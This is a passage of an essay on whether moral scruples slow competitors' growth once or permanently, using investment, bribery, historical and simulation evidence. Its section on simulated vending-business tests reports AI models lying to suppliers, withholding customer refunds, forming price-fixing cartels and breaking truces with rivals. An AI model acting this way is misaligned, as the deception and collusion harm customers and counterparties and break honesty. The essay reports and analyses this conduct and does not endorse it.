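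Enforcement takes the least from the majority while the rule-breaker is small. If watching and punishing the rule-breaker each year takes resources equal to 5 percent of what it holds, a majority with 99 percent of all resources gives up only 0.05 percentage points of annual growth. Once the rule-breaker holds half of all resources, enforcement at the same rate lowers the majority's annual growth by 5 points, which may well be more than the growth it lost by following the rule.

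The outcome also depends on how the majority shares the burden. Suppose a twentieth of its members carry all of it while the rule-breaker is still small. They grow about one percentage point a year more slowly than everyone else they protect, and the difference increases as they shrink. The majority has then closed the gap with the rule-breaker by slowing the growth of its own most conscientious members, who eventually lack the resources to continue. The majority can prevent this by making everyone contribute, but then it also has to detect and punish the members who don't.

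No fine works if d, the probability of detection, is zero. Jessica Taylor remarks in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Her theorem still holds because each group in the majority, like the minority, has to coordinate only within itself. Enforcement, however, requires the majority to spy on the minority. How long the majority can fail to detect a rule-breaker before being overtaken depends on the size of the rule-breaker's advantage. A hidden rule-breaker that starts with 1 percent of resources and grows one percentage point a year faster than the rest takes centuries to reach half, so the majority has many chances to notice. With a 20-point advantage, it takes 23 years.

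### The dangers of enforcement

Carlsmith accepts that the best futures would probably require much of this kind of prevention, at least against locust-like values, but he finds it frightening. Preventing anyone from gaining an advantage through bad values could mean limits on reproduction, technology, military power and settlement in space, and even a ban on creating agents with certain values. He compares such control to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The control would also have to survive unforeseen shocks and changes in the enforcers' own values. A failed attempt could produce tyranny, or a stagnant world in which incumbents suppress anyone who might do better.

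How much control is needed to enforce a rule depends on what the rule forbids. Courts can punish fraud after it happens, using accounts and witnesses, without restricting what people want. To prevent the rise of an agent that merely cares more about growth than others do, someone must judge people's aims before they have harmed anyone. Christiano's proposal is most plausible for rules that courts can enforce after the fact, such as bans on theft, deception and coercion, which cover most of what ordinary side constraints forbid.

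Even limited enforcement creates an agent strong enough to take resources from everyone else. If it takes 1 percent a year from the people it protects and reinvests the money in its own power, it lowers their growth rate, which is the kind of loss they set it up to prevent. Basu (2021), in *Conventions, Morals and Strategy*, uses two new games to show that conventions and leaders, the supposed pillars of social order, can both malfunction. He suggests that people design conventions in advance to limit the leader's power. Setting limits early matters in a long competition because an enforcer that has already outgrown the majority can ignore any limits added later.

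## What real competitors have paid for their scruples

Theory can suggest which kind of loss a scruple will cause, but only measurement can show how large it is. Nobody has a century of records for two competitors that differ only in one scruple, which would be the ideal evidence. Researchers do have records of investors, firms and one empire that gave something up on principle or because a law required it, along with some models and simulations. Most of this research addressed other questions, so one has to work out from the numbers whether the loss was a level loss or a rate loss.

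### Investors who refuse to own certain companies

Investment funds allow the cleanest comparison, because anyone can calculate what a fund would have earned with the shares it refused to buy. Norway's sovereign wealth fund publishes this calculation. It has excluded some companies for their products, such as tobacco and certain weapons, and others for their conduct. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025*, the fund's equity benchmark has returned 2.42 percentage points less since 2006 than it would have without ethical exclusions, or 0.03 points a year. The product exclusions lowered the return by 3.51 points, mostly because of weapons manufacturers. The conduct exclusions raised it by 1.10 points, with a particularly large gain from avoiding companies that had caused severe environmental damage.

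If a gap of 0.03 percentage points a year lasted for 50 years, the fund would end up 1.5 percent smaller than an identical fund with no exclusions. It would take about 2,300 years to fall to half the other fund's size.

The total of 2.42 points is cumulative, but such figures are easily mistaken for annual ones. When the cumulative loss stood at 1.6 points, *ESG strategy hits Norway's sovereign wealth fund* (Goh, 2018) reported that the fund had returned 1.6 points less "on an annualised basis". That cannot be right, because the same article puts the cost of all the product exclusions at about 0.1 points a year. Losing 1.6 points a year would leave a fund 55 percent smaller after 50 years than it would otherwise have been.

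The 2018 figures also help show whether the loss compounds. Portfolio Adviser reported that conduct exclusions had by then added 0.9 points in total, or 0.04 a year. At the same ratio of total to annual effect, an overall loss of 1.6 points was about 0.07 points a year, so after twelve years the fund was about 0.8 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. After twenty years, at 0.03 points a year, it was about 0.6 percent smaller. The loss in percentage points rose only because the index had grown so much.

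These estimates use rounded figures, and the list of excluded companies kept changing. But a steady gap in growth rates should have increased the shortfall by about two thirds between the two dates, and the shortfall didn't increase at all. So far, the exclusions have caused a tiny loss that varies with how well the excluded companies perform.

IPE, which covers institutional investors, reports that a recent boom in defence shares has made it harder to justify excluding weapons makers, and that some asset owners have dropped all their ethical screens while others have introduced stronger ones. In Norway, the government appointed a committee in November 2025 to review the fund's ethical rules, and temporary guidelines stop the central bank from excluding more companies in the meantime. An investor who drops a scruple when it becomes expensive limits the loss, but a rule that can be dropped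 for that reason is not a side constraint in Nozick's strict sense.

Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The price of sin*, proposed a reason why ethical exclusions should reduce investors' returns. If pension funds, universities and religious organizations avoid a company's shares, the shares become cheaper, and anyone willing to own them earns more on each dollar invested. The authors tested this on American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, whose shares investors call sin stocks. Between 1965 and 2006, these shares were 15 to 20 percent cheaper than others relative to measures such as earnings and book value. They also returned 0.26 percentage points a month more than shares in comparable businesses, such as food and hotels, after adjusting for four standard influences on returns. That is about 3 percentage points a year, or 2.5 without tobacco.

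A gap of 3 points a year would leave an investor with 22 percent of a rival's wealth after 50 years, but only if the rival owned nothing except sin stocks. Most investors own a little of everything. If sin stocks make up a fraction w of the market and beat it by d points a year, an investor who leaves them out falls behind the market by

w·d/(1 − w)

*Sin Stocks Revisited* (Blitz and Fabozzi, 2017) reports that alcohol, tobacco and weapons companies made up an average of 2.5 percent of the American market from 1963 to 2016. It also cites an earlier study of 21 countries in which sin stocks beat the market by over 3 percentage points a year. With that market share and a 3-point gap, an investor who excludes these stocks falls behind the market by 0.08 points a year and after 50 years has about 4 percent less than one who held the whole market. This loss is larger than the Norwegian fund's,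 but still small.

A rival could do better by buying more of these shares. If it put a fifth of its money into them, it would earn 0.6 percentage points a year more than an investor who owned none, and after 50 years that investor would have 74 percent of the rival's wealth. The rival would also take on more risk, and it could keep this up only while it was fairly small, because once it owned the whole sector, any further savings would have to go into ordinary shares.

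The higher returns may have little to do with sin. In Blitz and Fabozzi's American data, sin stocks returned 0.47 percentage points a month more than their exposure to market risk would predict. When they also adjusted for how profitable companies were and how cautiously they invested, the difference became statistically indistinguishable from zero. They found the same in Europe and in their global sample. In Japan, the difference wasn't significant even before these adjustments. In *Sin Stocks Are Profitable*, Swedroe describes a separate test by Richey in which an advantage of 2.5 to 2.9 percentage points a year fell to 0.1 after similar adjustments.

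On this account, tobacco companies did well because they were profitable and didn't overexpand, and similar companies selling soap would have done about as well. Blitz and Fabozzi point out that an investor who simply drops the tobacco shares still loses some return. The loss recurs and grows with the portfolio, so it is a rate loss, but a very small one for an investor who would otherwise have held the whole market.

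### Firms that stop paying bribes

Bribery is harder to study because firms hide it. The UK Bribery Act 2010 was close to an experiment because it raised the cost of bribery for British firms but not for many of their foreign competitors. Zeume (2017) found in *Bribes and Firm Value* that around the time the Act passed, British firms operating in very corrupt countries lost value and their non-British competitors there gained value.

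In a 2013 draft, Zeume estimated that the UK Bribery Act reduced the value of a British firm operating only in the most corrupt regions by 6.2 percent relative to one operating only in the least corrupt. The effect was stronger for firms that American anti-bribery law did not already cover. Zeume's summary for the Cato Institute puts the loss at $10 million or more for each firm in the most exposed fifth of British firms. Direct competitors that the Act did not cover had returns 0.5 percent higher than comparable non-British firms. The Act is a legal constraint rather than a moral one, but a firm that gave up bribery on principle would probably lose much the same business.

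A fall in share price can't by itself separate a level loss from a rate loss, because the price already reflects everything investors expect to happen later. By a standard formula, a share is worth

D/(r − g)

where D is next year's dividend, r is the yearly return that shareholders require and g is the growth rate of dividends. Suppose r − g is 4 percent. A 6.2 percent fall in price could mean that dividends will be 6.2 percent lower from now on but grow as fast as before. It could equally mean that next year's dividend is unchanged but later ones grow 0.26 points a year more slowly. After 200 years, dividends are still 6.2 percent lower in the first case and 41 percent lower in the second.

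Sales figures are more informative. In a 2016 draft, Zeume reported that British firms' sales in corrupt regions grew 12 percentage points more slowly than their non-British competitors' sales, and that the British firms also expanded their subsidiary networks there more slowly. This large loss in growth rate affects only part of a firm's business. If a tenth of the firm's sales come from corrupt regions, the first shortfall reduces its total growth by 1.2 percentage points. Those regions then make up a smaller share of the business, so later shortfalls have less effect. Even if the firm leaves the regions entirely, it loses only a tenth of its sales.

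Refusing to bribe therefore acts like a one-time loss unless corrupt markets grow faster than honest ones, in which case the firm has shut itself out of the markets that matter most in the long run. Zeume's draft came out less than six years after the Act, too soon to show whether the difference in growth would last.

The Act also had benefits. *Do Anti-Bribery Laws Reduce the Cost of Equity?* (Kim, Rees and Sila, 2020) found that r fell significantly for British firms with high exposure to bribery, and that their internal controls improved. A lower r raises the share price and makes expansion cheaper to finance. If Zeume's result is also right, investors must have expected the loss of business to outweigh this benefit.

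In *An Analysis of Firms' Self-Reported Anticorruption Efforts*, Healy and Serafeim studied ratings of firms' efforts to prevent corruption by the anticorruption group Transparency International. The ratings are based on firms' own reports, so they might not reflect real effort. Healy and Serafeim first accounted for other influences on the ratings, such as a firm's country, industry and governance. Firms that still rated low appeared more often in later news about corruption, which suggests that the ratings do reflect real effort.

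The low-rated firms also had faster sales growth, but in very corrupt markets this growth went with falling profitability. In an earlier draft, Healy and Serafeim put the net effect on the firms' value close to zero. For example, if a firm's sales rise from 100 to 110 while its profit margin falls from 10 to 9 percent, its profit falls from 10 to 9.9, leaving slightly less to reinvest. Sales alone would suggest a rate loss for the scrupulous firms, but the figures for value show neither kind of loss. However, the firms chose their own policies, so good management may have made some firms both more honest and more profitable.

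How much an honest firm loses also depends on whether its rivals get caught. *What determines the return to bribery?* examines bribery cases from around the world, all of which came to light. For the median firm, a bribe that got it caught had a net present value close to zero. Before anyone was caught, each extra dollar of bribe was associated with an extra 6 to 9 dollars of firm value. Firms that never got caught presumably did better.

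U4, a research centre on corruption, says the firm-level evidence is contested, partly because data are scarce. It also cites analysis suggesting that bribery costs firms more than it brings in over the long run, because one bribe leads to another and the bribes take up more and more of their time and money. If so, refusing to bribe would eventually raise a firm's growth rate, but the studies of the Bribery Act cover too few years to test this.

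### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, observe that states almost never sacrifice significant income, lives or security for moral goals abroad. Their main exception is Britain's sixty-year campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. At its peak around 1850, the campaign occupied over 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but they reduced the trade only modestly at best. The large drop came after Brazil, the biggest remaining market, passed its own law against the trade in 1850.

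A side constraint against slave trading would have required Britain only to stop trading in slaves itself. Britain also sent warships to stop everyone else, which served the goal of suppressing the trade. Its spending on the patrols is therefore a better guide to the cost of enforcing a moral rule on others than to the cost of following one.

Fleet sizes and captured ships measure Britain's effort, but not whether the campaign slowed its growth or only left it with less to spend. That depends on what the country gave up to pay for the campaign. Suppose a campaign takes 1 percent of national income every year for sixty years. If households pay for it by consuming less, investment and growth continue as before. If the money comes out of investment, a country that had been investing 10 percent of its income invests a tenth less.

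In Solow's model, if capital earns a third of national income, such a fall would eventually lower income by about 5 percent, and income would recover after the campaign ended. If growth is instead proportional to size, it would fall from 2 percent a year to 1.8 percent. After sixty years the country would be 11 percent poorer than it would otherwise have been. It would stay that far behind, but the gap would stop growing when the campaign ended, so even this loss amounts to a one-time, permanent drop in income.

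### Careful laboratories

A scrupulous practice can become rare even if no competitor that follows it shrinks, because newcomers may copy competitors who don't follow it. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, model how this could happen in research. In their model, laboratories that use careless methods produce more publishable results, and laboratories that publish more have more imitators, so careless methods can spread without anyone trying to cheat.

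Suppose that careful laboratories publish four papers for every five from careless ones, and that new laboratories copy old ones in proportion to the papers they publish. The ratio of careful to careless laboratories then falls by a fifth in each generation. If half of the laboratories are careful at the start, about 10 percent are careful after ten generations. This is a pure rate loss, and it continues as long as careless work brings more publications. If referees recognized and rejected a fifth of the careless papers, both kinds would publish at the same rate and the ratio would stop falling.

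Such models are weaker evidence than share prices, because a model can show only what would happen under its assumptions. *The natural selection of good science* (2020) offers a competing model. Neither model measures how quickly careful laboratories have lost ground to careless ones.

### Simulated vending machines

Researchers can run a simulated competition many times, which they can't do with a historical one. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, created a test called Vending-Bench in which AI models run a vending-machine business for a simulated year. According to TechFeed, each model starts with 500 dollars, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, and its score is its final bank balance. In another version, called Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

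Some AI models have used dishonesty to make money. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 across five runs, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged just under $5,500, Futurism reports. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 falsely told a supplier that it bought from nobody else and got a 40 percent discount. It placed only one more order with that supplier, so the lie brought a one-time gain. It also avoided paying refunds, which by its own account saved "hundreds of dollars over the year."

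Refusing refunds saves money for as long as customers complain, but the few hundred dollars saved is only about 5 percent of the final balance. Each model in Arena has one machine, which limits its sales. If a model can't use its profits to expand, its honest income and its savings on refunds each add a roughly constant amount every month. The dishonest gain then stays at about the same fraction of the total however long the business runs, so it is a level advantage. It would become a rate advantage if profits could buy more machines.

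*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, which Andon Labs subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less. Opus 4.8 kept only one of several dishonest tactics that earlier Claude models had used, price-fixing, and used it less often. But its scruples may not explain its low earnings. At the highest effort setting, it used about five times as much text for reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often and may have forgotten useful details. It also did poorly on another test, Blueprint-Bench 2.

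A later model, Claude Fable 5, went back to deceptive negotiation. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

In July 2026, three models competed in Arena, a vending test. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its competitors, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 also paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. Yet according to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, which had broken the fewest truces, with about $3,200.

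Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182, but TechFeed says it earned this in the version without competitors. GPT-5.6 Sol, which won in Arena, did not behave entirely honestly either, since it proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

These results can't show what honesty costs, because the three models differ in many ways besides honesty. The instructions may also encourage ruthlessness. *Andon Labs*, a profile of the company, says the Arena prompt for an earlier model included a threat to shut down agents that made too little profit. A year-end balance also can't show whether an advantage grew during the year. A better experiment would run the same model with and without a rule against lying, record each version's balance every month for several simulated years, and let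 both versions spend their profits on more machines.

### Why small growth-rate gaps are hard to detect

Even an investor with excellent records would struggle to tell whether a scruple was slowing the growth of her wealth. If a portfolio's yearly returns have a volatility of 15 percent, the standard error of its mean return over 50 years is 15/√50, or about 2.1 percentage points. The true mean could be 4 points higher or lower than the observed one. Checking the portfolio every month doesn't help, because its average growth depends only on its starting and ending values.

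Hong and Kacperczyk had about 500 months of data and removed much of the noise by measuring the difference between two groups of similar shares, but their standard error was still 0.13 points a month, or 1.6 points a year. Their estimate of about 3 points a year is compatible with a true advantage anywhere from roughly zero to 6 points. At the lower end, refusing to own these shares costs nothing. At the upper end, an investor who left out a sector making up 2.5 percent of the market would be about 7 percent behind the market after 50 years.

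Comparing two competitors works best when the same events affect both. If each has volatility σ and their yearly returns have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference between their mean returns after T years is

σ·√(2(1 − ρ)/T)

In the table, σ is 15 percent and a gap counts as detectable once it is twice the standard error. The test would still miss a true gap of that size about half the time.

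| Correlation between the competitors' returns | Standard error after 50 years | Years to detect a 1-point gap | Years to detect a 0.1-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 points | 1,800 | 180,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 points | 180 | 18,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.3 points | 18 | 1,800 |

With a correlation of 0.9, a competitor with a one-point gap would typically have fallen to 17 percent of its original relative size by the time the gap became detectable.

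The Norwegian fund can compare its benchmark with and without exclusions almost perfectly, since the two indices consist mostly of the same shares. It knows fairly exactly what its exclusions have cost so far, but it can't be as sure what they will cost on average in future. If the difference between the two indices varies by 0.3 points from year to year, it would take 400 years to distinguish an average gap of 0.03 points from zero.

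Researchers can partly make up for short records by studying many competitors at once. A hundred independent pairs of firms would cut the standard error to a tenth of what one pair gives. But firms in the same market suffer the same recessions and changes in the law, so a hundred pairs usually provide much less information. A large sample covering five years also can't show whether a difference in growth will last for fifty. And a sample of existing firms leaves out those that failed, whether because of their scruples or because of fraud.

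A study that finds no significant cost may therefore have missed a large one. Suppose two firms with a correlation of 0.9 have grown at the same average rate for 50 years. The scrupulous firm's true growth rate could still be 1.9 points lower than its rival's, with good luck hiding the gap so far. If its luck were only average over the next 50 years, it would fall to 39 percent of its rival's size.

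## Permitted substitutes that keep the growth rate

A rate-preserving substitute is a permitted strategy that may cost something once but leaves the growth rate almost unchanged. For example, a competitor that refuses to steal a harbour can buy one. The competitor doesn't have to do what its rival does, as long as it grows as fast. How good the substitute has to be depends on the actual rivals. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes the economist Armen Alchian, who wrote in 1950 that the award in a race "goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." An honest shipper can therefore keep up with lazy smugglers using a less profitable substitute than it would need against busy ones.

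### How fast the gap has to close

If growth is proportional to size, an agent's share avoids shrinking toward zero only if its growth-rate gap, added up over all time, is finite. A gap that shrinks toward zero can still fail this test if it shrinks too slowly.

Suppose a substitute initially leaves a growth-rate gap of one percentage point. If the gap halves every ten years, the cumulative gap is 0.01 × 10/ln 2, or 0.144, and the agent loses about 13 percent of its relative size in total. Now suppose the gap stays at one point for ten years and then shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so that it is half a point in year 20 and a tenth of a point in year 100. The agent then loses another 7 percent of its relative size each time the elapsed time doubles, so its share goes to zero.

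| What happens to the one-point gap | Relative size after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never shrinks | 37% | under 0.01% | effectively zero |
| It shrinks like 1/t after year 10 | 72% | 57% | 29% |
| It shrinks like 1/t² after year 10 | 83% | 82% | 82% |
| It halves every ten years from the start | 87% | 87% | 87% |

Blume and Easley prove a similar result about traders who learn the odds from experience. All the traders are equally patient and eventually learn the truth, but those who must estimate more unknown quantities learn more slowly. These slower learners vanish, even though their total shortfall grows only logarithmically with time. If a trader with logarithmic utility has one extra quantity to estimate, her relative wealth falls roughly in proportion to 1/√t, so it drops to a tenth when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. Her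 average shortfall per round tends to zero, so her decline would not show up in the average.

Even if a substitute matches the rival's average growth, it may fail to keep an agent's share above zero if its risks are different. In the same survey, several traders have equal survival indices, and one of them makes bets that lie between the others'. If there are at least four possible outcomes, that trader almost surely vanishes, because whichever outcomes occur more often than expected, one of the others gains more from them than she does.

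Most agents want more than a share above zero. Suppose that an agent starts with a share s of all resources and wants to keep at least a fraction f of that share. With a one-time loss c and a cumulative gap Δ, it succeeds if

−ln(1 − c) + Δ ≤ ln[(1 − f·s)/(f·(1 − s))]

Suppose an agent starts with half of all resources and wants to keep at least nine tenths of that share. The natural logarithm of the ratio of its resources to everyone else's can then fall by at most 0.20. A substitute that takes a tenth of the agent's resources at the start lowers this logarithm by 0.105. The remaining 0.095 allows the agent to grow one percentage point a year slower than its competitors for nine and a half years, or to have a smaller gap in growth for longer.

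### Buying what a rival would steal

The most direct substitute is to get the same asset by a permitted route at a higher price. Suppose two firms each own 100 units, and each can get a harbour worth 20. One steals its harbour and has 120 units. The other pays 30, because the owner knows how badly the firm needs it, and has 90. If the harbours earn the same returns and both firms then grow at the same rate, the honest firm stays at 75 percent of the thief's size. Had the firms started at equal size, a permanent one-point gap in annual growth would produce the same difference in about 29 years.

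A substitute keeps the growth rate only if the firm pays the premium once. If the firm pays a premium p on all new capital, each pound of profit buys less capacity, and growth falls from g to g/(1 + p). A 10 percent premium lowers growth from 5 to 4.55 percent a year and halves the firm's relative size in about 150 years. If only a tenth of its new capital carries the premium, halving takes about 1,400 years.

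The owner of a bottleneck may also refuse every offer, and a firm that will never use force gives him little reason to settle. The firm can then build a second harbour if the coast has another site, but building takes time, and under increasing returns the firm could lose most of its relative size through the delay alone. Some forbidden gains have no permitted equivalent. An extortionist profits because he doesn't have to pay for what he takes, so buying the same thing can't produce the same gain.

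### Living on less

An agent with a lower return can make up for it by consuming less and reinvesting more, because its growth rate is its reinvestment rate multiplied by its return. Suppose a rival earns 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of that, so it grows at 4 percent. An agent whose moral constraints reduce its return to 4.5 percent has to reinvest 89 percent to keep up.

To match its rival's growth, the scrupulous agent must reinvest a modestly larger share of its earnings, which leaves it half as much to spend as the rival. On 100 units, the rival earns 5, reinvests 4 and spends 1. The agent earns 4.5 and must also reinvest 4, which leaves it 0.5. If the rival reinvests 90 percent of its earnings, the agent has to reinvest everything to keep up. If both reinvest everything, the agent falls behind, and its relative size halves every 139 years.

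Many rivals leave room for this method because their owners want to be paid. Blume and Easley report Dutta and Radner's result that a firm maximizing the expected value of its dividends never retains more than a certain amount of its earnings, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A rival with locust-like values has no reason to pay anything out, so it leaves no room for this method.

Thrift also runs against ordinary incentives, because saving is less rewarding when returns fall, and a sensible person may well save less. In Blume and Easley's incomplete market, the accurate trader who lost out to an optimist was saving the amount he judged best.

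Cutting consumption may also mean cutting things the group has a duty to provide. A community that closes its hospitals to offset what it loses by trading honestly has probably only replaced one wrong with another.

### Owning part of the rival

A competitor that can't match a rival's growth can buy some of it. Suppose that an agent puts a fraction w of its wealth into the rival's shares and leaves it there, while the rest grows more slowly by δ. Its wealth relative to the rival's, compared with the starting ratio, is then

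w + (1 − w)·e^(−δt)

If the agent holds a fifth of its wealth in the rival's shares and the rest grows one percentage point a year slower than the rival, it has 49 percent of its original relative size after a century, compared with 37 percent without the shares. After five centuries it has about 20 percent instead of 0.7 percent. Its relative size never falls below 20 percent, so owning the shares turns a permanent loss in growth rate into a limited loss in size.

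The formula assumes that shares cost no more than the assets behind them. If other buyers foresee the rival's growth, they will bid up the price. At twice the value of the assets, the same money buys half as much of the rival, and the floor drops to 10 percent. Shares also depend on the rival keeping its promises to shareholders, and a rival that grows by breaking promises may not keep them. Many competitors, such as armies, have no shares to sell.

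Wei Dai gave the example of a strategy he had failed to copy when he turned down a chance to invest in the AI company Anthropic. He said he didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans, take part in activities that he thought increased the risk of catastrophe, or become biased in its favour. When a questioner suggested that he could have done a lot of good with 350 times the money, he replied that he had no regrets, partly because he found it hard to identify people who could spend it without doing more harm than good.

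Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, including Anthropic and DeepMind, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He invested because he considered AI a threat and hoped to steer it toward safety. He wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", but he came to believe the strategy had been doomed. His shares gave him a stake in the companies' growth but little control over what they did.

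Tallinn has since defended a policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on making it safer. He argues that well-known founders can raise the money without him and that his giving rises with his wealth. He also thinks the world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly, which is when his shares are likely to be worth most. He concedes that shares in private companies are hard to sell, so the policy works badly if there is little time left.

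Tallinn's point about founders is a good answer to someone who wants to reduce harm, because refusing to invest would change almost nothing, but it is a weaker answer to someone with a side constraint, which concerns what the person does. Complicity is also hard to avoid, because the extra return that closes the gap comes from the forbidden strategy. If an honest shipper earns 5 percent from its own fleet and 6 percent from shares in a smuggling firm, the extra point is the profit from smuggling. The shipper could give that point away, but its money would then grow at 5 percent again, leaving it no better off against its rival.

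The shipper might answer that profiting from a wrong isn't the same as committing it. This is more convincing if the shipper buys existing shares from another investor, since the smugglers receive nothing from the sale, than if it buys newly issued shares and so pays for the smugglers' ships.

### Research into a permitted method

A firm that refuses to use forced labour can pay engineers to build a machine that does the same work. If they succeed, the firm can grow as fast as rivals that use forced labour. Unlike thrift or share ownership, the machine can also end the use of forced labour, because rivals will switch to it if it is cheaper.

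How quickly the research gets harder determines whether the cumulative gap stays finite. Suppose the gap is inversely proportional to the stock of ideas about the permitted method, and a research team of fixed size finds new ideas according to Jones's equation, in which the exponent a measures how much existing ideas help. The gap then shrinks like t^(−1/(1−a)). If earlier ideas make later ones easier to find (a is above 0), the cumulative gap is finite. If each idea is as hard to find as the last (a is 0), the gap shrinks only like 1/t, so the cumulative gap grows without limit and the firm's share still goes to zero.

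A firm in that position can enlarge the team over time, but research costs money that it could have used to grow. Spending a fixed fraction of its resources on research every year would permanently lower its growth rate. A research budget that grows more slowly than the firm avoids this. Suppose the firm has 100 units and grows at about 5 percent a year, and its research budget starts at 0.3 units and grows at 2 percent. By the earlier formula for rising costs, the research is equivalent to a one-time loss of 0.3/(0.05 − 0.02), or 10 units. In Jones's equation, the growing budget also makes the gap shrink exponentially for any a below 1, so the total losses from the gap and from the research are both finite.

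Research into a permitted substitute helps only if it improves the permitted method relative to the forbidden one. Faster ships help a smuggler as much as an honest shipper, so an honest firm that develops them but can't keep the design to itself has funded its rival's progress. The rival can also do its own research. If coercion becomes more profitable as fast as the machines meant to replace it improve, the gap doesn't shrink. No invention can replace a strategy whose whole purpose is to take something from people who don't want to give it up.

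### When the copy is as bad as the original

A substitute that more closely resembles the forbidden strategy preserves more of the growth, but is also more likely to be wrong for the same reason. A firm that won't bribe customs officers might hire a local agent and ask no questions when he pays them out of his fee. Its goods then clear customs as fast as those of a rival that pays bribes, though nobody on its own staff has paid one. Philosophers call this avoision, a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion".

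One way to justify a substitute is to say that it only allows a harm. For example, a shipping firm that would never sink a rival's ship might keep quiet about a sandbank in the ship's path. The rival loses the ship either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* notes that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think doing harm is no worse than allowing it, while their opponents almost universally disagree. Those opponents may therefore permit many more substitutes, although they could still hold that sailors have a duty to warn one another.

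Carlsmith argues in *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* that the distinction between doing harm and allowing it doesn't matter in the right way to the victims. The drowning crew has no reason to care whether the other firm sank the ship or kept silent. A competitor that accepts this objection might conclude either that silence is as wrong as sinking the ship, and lose a substitute that preserves its growth rate, or that sinking the ship was never worse than silence, and lose confidence in its constraint.

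Another justification appeals to intention, since many people think it worse to aim at a harm than to foresee it as a side effect. A firm may cut its prices to attract customers, knowing that a weaker competitor will close, or it may sell below cost in order to close the competitor. The firm can describe the second plan as the first, so it helps to ask whether the plan would still be profitable without the harm. If the competitor survives, an ordinary price cut still brings in customers, but selling below cost only loses money. Likewise, the customs agent's fee is worth paying only if the officers take the bribe.

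Ruling out every gain that depends on a wrong would be too strict, since a locksmith profits only because there are burglars but does nothing to help them. A substitute looks most like the original wrong when the agent's gain depends on the wrong and the agent also contributes to it. Hiring the customs agent meets both conditions, as does buying new shares in the smuggling firm. Buying existing shares brings a gain that depends on smuggling but contributes very little to it. Buying a harbour from a willing owner, living on less and developing a machine are normally acceptable.

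A firm tempted to bribe through the customs agent should also remember why it adopted a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* lists categorical prohibitions among the strengths of duty-based ethics, and a prohibition loses most of that strength if anyone can get around it by hiring someone. Indirect consequentialists, who judge rules by their results and acts by the rules, would also reject this workaround, because a rule that allowed bribery through agents would have much the same results as one that allowed bribery.

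### How much matching is enough

In an endless race, approximate strategy-stealing requires substitutes that preserve the agent's growth rate, because any permanent gap in growth rates eventually pushes its share below whatever fraction it hoped to keep. If the race ends, the agent may need much less. The next table uses the formula for c and Δ to show how long an agent can tolerate a one-point gap with no substitute and no other loss.

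| Starting share | Years until it has nine tenths of that share | Years until it has half of that share |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 249 | 462 |
| 50% | 20 | 110 |
| 10% | 12 | 75 |

In Christiano's example, a group that starts with 99 percent of everything can keep its moral constraints for more than two centuries without trying to match its rival, and still hold 89 percent, about nine-tenths of its original share. This supports his view that such constraints may not matter much, at least if the competition is short. An agent that starts with 10 percent can keep nine-tenths of its original share for only twelve years, or half of it for 75 years.

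Some agents don't care about shares. A community that only wants to keep its own valley needs enough resources to feed and defend itself, and the rest of the world can outgrow it as long as nobody attacks. That is a large assumption, because the resources it needs for defence probably rise with those of potential attackers.

The case for substitutes that keep the growth rate is therefore strongest for small agents in races with much growth still to come. A large group that can stop its rivals from using the forbidden strategy may not need a substitute.

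### Which scruples survive

Relying on substitutes has an uncomfortable consequence. Some constraints have cheap substitutes and others don't, so long competition would select among the constraints themselves.

Suppose three communities start with equal wealth and each keeps a different moral rule. The first has a perfect substitute for what its rule forbids. The second has a substitute that leaves its annual growth rate a tenth of a percentage point lower, and the third has one that leaves it a full point lower. After 500 years, the first holds 62 percent of their combined wealth, the second 38 percent and the third 0.4 percent. An observer at that point might think moral rules barely slow growth, because hardly anyone would still be keeping the rule that slows it most.

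The rules that slow growth the most may well be the most important, such as those that protect people with nothing to offer in return. Selection would also favour lenient interpretations of the same rule. If two firms both forbid bribery, the one that still permits hiring the customs agent grows faster.

This is a serious objection to treating survival as evidence that a morality is sound, but a weaker objection to using substitutes. Without substitutes, every scruple that slows growth would lose ground, including those that substitutes could have preserved. Competitors can also influence how much each scruple slows their growth. If they direct their research toward the rules with the largest gaps, fewer of those rules will disappear.

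Selection may be less tidy than the three communities suggest. Competition acts on whole people and firms, so a rule can survive because of their other traits. *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) lists a correlation between traders' patience and their beliefs among the reasons markets may fail to select for correct beliefs. Similarly, if the people with the costliest scruples also save the most, their scruples might survive because of their thrift. Their scruples will disappear sooner if they save the least.

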